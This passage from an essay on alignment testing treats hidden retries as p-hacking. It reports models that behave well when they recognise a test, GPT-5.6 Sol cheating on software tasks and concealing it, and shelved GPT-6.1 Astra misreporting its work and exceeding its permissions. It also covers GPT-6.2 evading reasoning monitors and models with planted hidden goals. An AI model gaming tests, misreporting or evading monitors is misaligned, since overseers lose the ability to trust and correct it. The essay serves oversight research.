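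Some developers fail four times and pass on the fifth attempt. In the first world, half of the remaining developers pass at each attempt and stop, so 625 are still trying at the fifth. About 312 of them pass, and about 281 of those have aligned models. In the second world, 6,561 are still trying, and 656 of them pass. The probability that a model passing on the fifth attempt is aligned is therefore 281 out of about 969, or 29%.

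A pass on the same test is much weaker evidence of alignment after four failures, even though the developer hid nothing and tested each model only once. The failures are evidence against the training recipes in general, including the next one. The table compares the three calculations. For retesting, the first column gives the number of tries the developer allows herself, and for the other two it gives the attempt on which she gets a pass.

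| Attempts | Scrap failures, 10% of recipes work | Retest one model, report only the pass | Scrap failures, unknown share of recipes work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 2% |

MacDermott agreed with the commenter that scrapping failures helps only if some ideas work and others don't. But he doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment was easy, so he thought testing would still be useful. He also accepted that his figures might be too generous. If only 1% of recipes work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop or train against the detector, and that argument requires only that a third option exists.

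The last column is the most realistic of the three in one respect, since no developer knows her base rate. It is also the most sensitive to our starting assumptions. Someone who starts out more confident that many recipes work will need to see more failures before losing that confidence.

### A test that the model can recognise

Alignment testing also differs from p-hacking because a language model can react to the test it reads. It may notice that the company in the scenario is fictional or the temptation too convenient, and behave differently as a result. People in a psychology experiment may also guess what it is about, but once the researcher has recorded their answers, the data can't react to her analysis.

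Suppose half of all misaligned models recognise the test and behave well for that reason. All of these pass, along with 10% of the other misaligned models, so the pass rate of misaligned models rises from 10% to 55%. A model that passes a single test, with no hidden retries, then has a 15% probability of being aligned, about as low as after ten hidden tries. If every misaligned model recognises the test, the probability after a pass is 9%, which is lower than the base rate because the only models that still fail are aligned ones.

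Evidence that models recognise tests became much stronger in September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators for testing it or refused to answer about 13% of the time, far more often than earlier models. According to Anthropic, it generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing a test.

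A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, and that had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explains only part of its improvement over them.

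Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles. That would be better than the model deliberately deceiving its evaluators, but the test would still poorly predict how the model behaves in real work, where it gets no such reminder. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that recognising the tests partly explained the low rates of deception it found. OpenAI has since written that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results, and named its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as examples.

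The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that a method that recreates real use sharply reduced this. OpenAI says the method predicted most kinds of risky behaviour well, and that test and real use differed by a factor of ten or more only for one kind of cheating in GPT-5.4. If that holds up, models recognise tests partly because the tests are unrealistic, and developers can improve them.

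Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model could have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned them less. We can't tell which from what the models write, so Anthropic's look inside the model is more informative.

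When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since more serious problems would probably have been noticed too. METR added that it might worry more if future models behaved much better, because they might have learned to evade detection.

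The formula supports this up to a point, even though it sounds as if METR would count any result as bad news. A much cleaner result is good news if the developer has changed the model's goals, but bad news if training has raised the pass rate of misaligned models. The result alone doesn't show which happened, so METR would need to know what the developer did between tests.

### Training that resembles the test

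Developers sometimes disclose part of this. In September 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which reports the model's safety tests. Six days later it revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training and how one of the tests was related to training.

That test is a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that OpenAI plants among difficult hacking problems to see whether the model declines to exploit it. The revision also explains how the honeypot relates to an incident in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

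A test that OpenAI built after training a model can't have influenced that training. If a developer instead trains a model on situations like the one in the test, a pass shows mainly that the model has learned to handle that situation. This may be exactly what the developer needs to know after an incident. If its agents have just attacked another company, for example, it should train them not to do it again. But the pass is weak evidence about how the model behaves in situations that neither the training nor the test covered.

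OpenAI added in the same revision that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and the evidence of evaluation awareness. Even if a model can't recognise a test, the rule of three limits which failure rates a clean record can rule out.

Pressure to pass these tests is also growing. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives developers a reason to adjust a model until it passes.

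### Automated repair and unseen tests

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did nothing but adjust models to get better scores. This amounts to retraining until a model passes, and the agents did it faster than any human team could. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten problems, such as deception, flattery or compliance with disguised harmful requests. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

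Chen and colleagues took unusual care to check whether the improvements were real. The agents never saw the questions in the benchmarks they were trying to improve on. The researchers also hid another benchmark for each problem from the agents entirely, and the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They point out that this turned it into a validation set, so they needed another test that had played no part in any choice. For this they used Petri, an automated auditor that converses with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and at almost every conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

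This is good evidence that retraining against tests can improve behaviour beyond those tests, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of MacDermott's example. The variety of tests seems to have mattered. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its existence. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. The human researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas.

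The study also covers only known problems that already have benchmarks. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title, which omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the results better.

The safeguard was weaker in the experiment closest to commercial practice. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet was working to raise the Petri score, Petri could no longer serve as the untouched test. The team did reject solutions that made the model more aware of being tested, which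 closes off one way of getting a good score without good behaviour.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

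The decision shows that a failed alignment test can stop a major release, at considerable cost to the developer. It also made the failure public, whereas readers don't learn of any failures when a developer reports only a pass.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. That would repair the existing model rather than introduce a new training method. Jain also said that GPT-6.1 had overcome earlier problems such as laziness. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one alignment failure can make another worse. A model that works harder but exceeds its instructions would fit that pattern, although nobody has shown that one change caused the other.

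OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was less than two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, and that it had paused training of its most capable systems for part of that time. The company resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

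Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he concludes from similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. His inference depends on whether GPT-6.2 behaves better because it recognises a test. More signs of recognition don't establish that recognition improves its behaviour. If it does, the same score is weaker evidence of alignment than it was for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 by repairing the model it had shelved, how much the new results show also depends on whether the repairs changed the model's goals or only its behaviour under test.

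## Which remedies could carry over to alignment testing?

In alignment testing, an evaluator can reword a scenario or excuse a failure, and a developer can retrain the model. Psychologists designed their remedies to limit choices like the evaluator's, and AI researchers have mostly used them for the same purpose.

### Preregistering the test

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, which limits how many versions a researcher can try. With a language model, another version takes seconds and costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that this makes preregistration more necessary for experiments on AI than for experiments on people.

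She lists 31 ways a researcher could adjust an experiment until it gives the desired result. Some are familiar, such as excluding outliers, and others are specific to AI, such as how long the model may think, which tools it has, and whether to rerun a failed response. In the bookkeeping test, the model might refuse to do the books in 20 of 100 runs. The evaluator could defend counting those runs as passes, counting them as failures, dropping them or repeating them.

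Vaccaro showed how much such choices can matter by testing models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, five questions, two rules for outliers, and three versions each of the instructions, the anchor's size and its presentation, for a total of 2,430 experiments. On a scale where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro presents this range only as an illustration, and it exaggerates the problem somewhat, because each experiment used one model and one question, while most researchers would average over several.

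One preregistration template covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for refusals and retries. If another model scores the answers, researchers also record that model's version and instructions. They disclose their pilot tests too, including how many prompts they tried. A developer could use the pilot-test field to report how many earlier versions of the model had failed.

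The economist John Horton and his colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that researchers need preregistration because cost no longer restrains them. That is a good reason to preregister, but the low cost also makes preregistration easier to evade, because a researcher can run the whole experiment in secret, keep the version that works, and then preregister it. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose pilot tests and encouraging them to share raw outputs, though she concedes that dishonest researchers can lie.

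She is also too optimistic about psychology's record. As part of her evidence that preregistered studies report more null results, she cites a comparison by van den Akker's team that found almost no difference.

### Waiting for the next model

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a protocol in which a researcher develops her procedure on current models and preregisters it, along with a rule for which future models qualify. She then runs it on the first qualifying model that any company releases. She can't secretly test her plan on that model before preregistering because the model doesn't exist yet.

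Thomas and colleagues designed the protocol for researchers who use language models to label data, and tried it on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models sorted 100 peer reviews into human-written and AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so all were presumably human-written. If a model labelled at least 3% as AI-written, they counted that as successful p-hacking. In the second task, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer calories about half the time, and the threshold for p-hacking was 53%.

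The team tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies. In the first task, p-hacking succeeded 23 times, and in 17 of those cases the same setup failed on the next model released. In the second task, 32 of 44 successes did not carry over. The team also preregistered its own experiment. When xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later, six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

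The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so we would expect about 69% of such lucky successes to disappear on the next model, close to the 73% that did. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two results in their table reached that. For this task, they mostly showed that lucky successes usually don't recur on another model, which doesn't tell us whether the protocol would stop a setup that reliably biases every model.

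An outside evaluator could easily use this protocol for alignment tests. She would finalize her test using today's models and run it once on the next release. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, she would have waited about two weeks on average. But if she published her plan in advance, the developer could train the next model on whatever it describes. She could prevent this by publishing only a hash, a short code calculated from the plan, and releasing the plan with the results. Nobody can work out the plan from the hash, but anyone can later use the hash to check that she didn't change the plan.

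### A preregistered safety study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used several of psychology's remedies in one safety evaluation. He tested whether models behave as well inside a scaffold as they do without one. A scaffold is software that might give a model tools, have a second copy criticise its answers, or split its work into parts. Six models answered 2,617 questions without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 resulting records. The questions came from benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras removed signs of which scaffold had produced an answer before a language model scored it.

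He had preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with intervals entirely inside the margin, so he could conclude that they made no important difference on average. The third scaffold, which splits questions into parts, lowered the score from 75.9% to 68.6%.

But the scaffold with a critic cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the text contained the answer. The average hid this loss because gains on other questions largely offset it. Similarly, in Study 329, headaches and dizziness obscured the psychiatric side effects. An equivalence test can't reveal a harm like this if the researcher runs it only on the average.

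Gringras traced part of the third scaffold's effect to the format of the questions. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. He put them back for five of the models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing. In a follow-up he labels exploratory, he used 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table gives the share of safe or correct answers on the main benchmarks.

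| What the questions measure | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoidance of social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones, so either developer could have truthfully claimed first place. Scoring could also have caused the difference, because a simple program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Either way, a choice few readers would notice changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras didn't include tests for deception or scheming, which may be more or less sensitive to format.

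Gringras also published a list of nine differences between his plan and the study, four of which he has since resolved. The rest include a different statistical model and a limit on answer length that he mistakenly set too low. The sycophancy questions he first registered turned out not to measure sycophancy, so he replaced them. He discarded 2,000 records that came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini. The reliability of the overall safety ranking was zero in earlier figures on his project page and 0.251 in the October paper, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

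Unlike most of the first psychologists to earn a preregistration badge, Gringras disclosed his departures from his plan, and none of them looks like p-hacking. But they suggest that even a careful developer would have to depart from her plan, and that readers would need a list like his to judge the result.

### Fixing the number of attempts

Repeated testing is normal in AI development. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before release. A binding plan could allow this cycle but set the pass mark, limit the number of attempts, and state what happens if they all fail.

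If a testing plan limits how many models a developer may submit, she can correct for the repeated attempts. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, she needs 299 clean trials from a single model. If she may submit three models and all of them misbehave at that rate, the chance that at least one passes rises from 5% to about 14%. Requiring 406 clean trials from each model brings it back to 5%. Simmons and colleagues rejected this sort of correction in psychology because nobody could count the choices behind a finding, but the number of models submitted under a plan is known.

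In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish every assumption they need to get from a test result to a claim of safety, and that outside experts review the reasons for each. Regulators could halt development if the reasons are inadequate. Most of the paper's examples are about dangerous capabilities. Evaluators often assume that a model that can't do a simplified version of a harmful task can't do the real one, and that it isn't deliberately underperforming. For an alignment test, the list might include the assumptions that the model can't tell the test from real work and that nobody trained it on similar situations.

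Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule might immediately stop much of AI development, and few developers would volunteer for that. The list would be useful even without the threat of a halt, because it would give outsiders specific claims to check, such as when the developer built the test.

Developers' current frameworks are looser. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies. Under these policies, the companies test models during training and before and after deployment. All three said they intended to explore outside oversight, and they could revise their policies as they learned more. Anthropic's policy requires extra safeguards when a model reaches specified capability and risk levels, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,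 Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cover released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally.

These commitments cover when to test and what protections a capable model needs, but they don't set a pass mark for alignment with a limit on retries. OpenAI comes closer with a "blocking" alignment evaluation that its staff must wait for before using a new model. But when the company says that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", outsiders can check whether GPT-6.2 met the same bar only if the company published that bar beforehand.

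### Keeping tests away from the people who train the model

A held-out test limits developers' freedom more directly, because they can't train a model on a test they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their AI agents, but then used it to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a held-out test. A developer under pressure to release a model would be tempted to do the same, so it would be better for an outside body to keep the tests.

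That body would have to decide how much to tell her. If she learns only whether the model passed, she has little to overfit to, which is the idea behind the Ladder, but she can't find out what went wrong. If she sees the transcripts, she can repair the model, but she can also train it to handle those particular scenarios. One compromise is to give her the transcripts and then retire the scenarios, which means somebody has to keep writing new ones.

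Keeping a test secret doesn't make it representative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A hidden test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested or the developer has trained it on similar scenarios.

### Planting a flaw

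Measuring how often a test misses misalignment requires a model that is known to be misaligned. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built such a model. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

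Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its replies, did not. These results are encouraging for audits with deep access, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. All the teams also studied the same model, and a goal that arose by accident might not leave such clear evidence in the training data.

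Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. In another game from 2025, run by the UK AI Security Institute, investigators couldn't reliably tell models trained to underperform on purpose from ordinary ones.

These experiments help to estimate the pass rate of misaligned models, for which the earlier calculations used a made-up number. Suppose, as before, that 10% of models are aligned and 90% of those pass. If an audit catches 42% of the misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to only 15%. The real figure may be higher, since an auditor can notice that something is wrong without identifying the goal.

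The miss rate may also be worse for a naturally misaligned model, because it depends on how the model acquired the flaw. In AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, investigators found a behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from documents describing it than from examples. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model a naturally misaligned one would resemble.

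Real weapons are rare in airport luggage, so some airports add images of fake weapons to the X-rays to check that screeners are paying attention. A developer could likewise secretly include models with planted flaws in her routine audits. If the auditors regularly passed those models, she would know not to trust their other passes much.

### Letting outsiders see the records

The best evidence of hidden failures in medicine came from the drug regulator's files. In AI, the developers hold the equivalent records, and in September 2026 some of them agreed to give outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on AI capabilities. As a first step, he wanted each leading company to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. They would report incidents and examine the training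 process as well as the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Outlook India reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Six METR employees were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk evaluators see, except for a few categories such as customer data, legal correspondence and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in certain narrow categories. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers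 employee-level access*.

With this access, METR could find out how many versions of a model failed an alignment test and what the developer changed between attempts. Publishing this information may be harder, since Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of its training as trade secrets. Even the number of failed versions alone would help readers a great deal while revealing very little to competitors.

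Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares them with the teams of examiners that regulators place in large banks. He is right about a full audit, but six people could probably track the attempts at one important test.

The evaluators' independence is a more serious concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. METR's position looks better, since Anthropic says evaluators with this level of access must not depend on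 it financially.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just fired three employees. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to talk to evaluators, who can't ask for records they don't know exist.

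All of this remains voluntary, unlike a drug company's reports to its regulator. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei called for similar rules in AI, with mandatory outside tests and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also asked for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

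Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, partly to attract staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes works but thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Competition is especially weak against hidden retries, because a company that discloses its failed attempts will look worse than one that doesn't, unless all companies have to disclose theirs.

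### When the plan is out of date

Developers can reasonably object that AI changes too fast for fixed plans. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI admitted that its safety rules were outdated and began rewriting them. Sticking to old tests in that situation would have improved only the appearance of safety. Fixed tests also become less useful as their contents leak into training data and as models learn to recognise them.

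Vaccaro allows for this with staged plans, in which the researcher decides in advance what would make her change the test. For example, she might switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right. A developer could write, "If the model mentions being tested in more than 10% of runs, we will replace the scenarios and report both sets of results." The researcher could also choose the method for writing scenarios in advance but wait until the day of the test to write them. Neither approach would help with a danger nobody had thought of. In that case she would have to depart from the plan and say so, as investigators in a medical trial do.

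Frequent model releases even help with the protocol that Thomas and colleagues propose, because they shorten the wait for the next model. The protocol does have to cover new and discontinued model families. Otherwise, the researcher could choose whichever model suits her.

Another objection is that people have found some of the most important model behaviours by accident while exploring, which strict plans might discourage. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. For alignment tests, we can go further, because failures and passes need different treatment. If an evaluator tries 500 unplanned scenarios and the model sabotages its work in one, she can rerun that scenario. If the sabotage keeps happening, she has found a real problem, however she came across it. But if she runs 500 tests and reports only the passes, she has shown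 very little. A developer therefore needs a plan only when she wants to claim that a model is safe.
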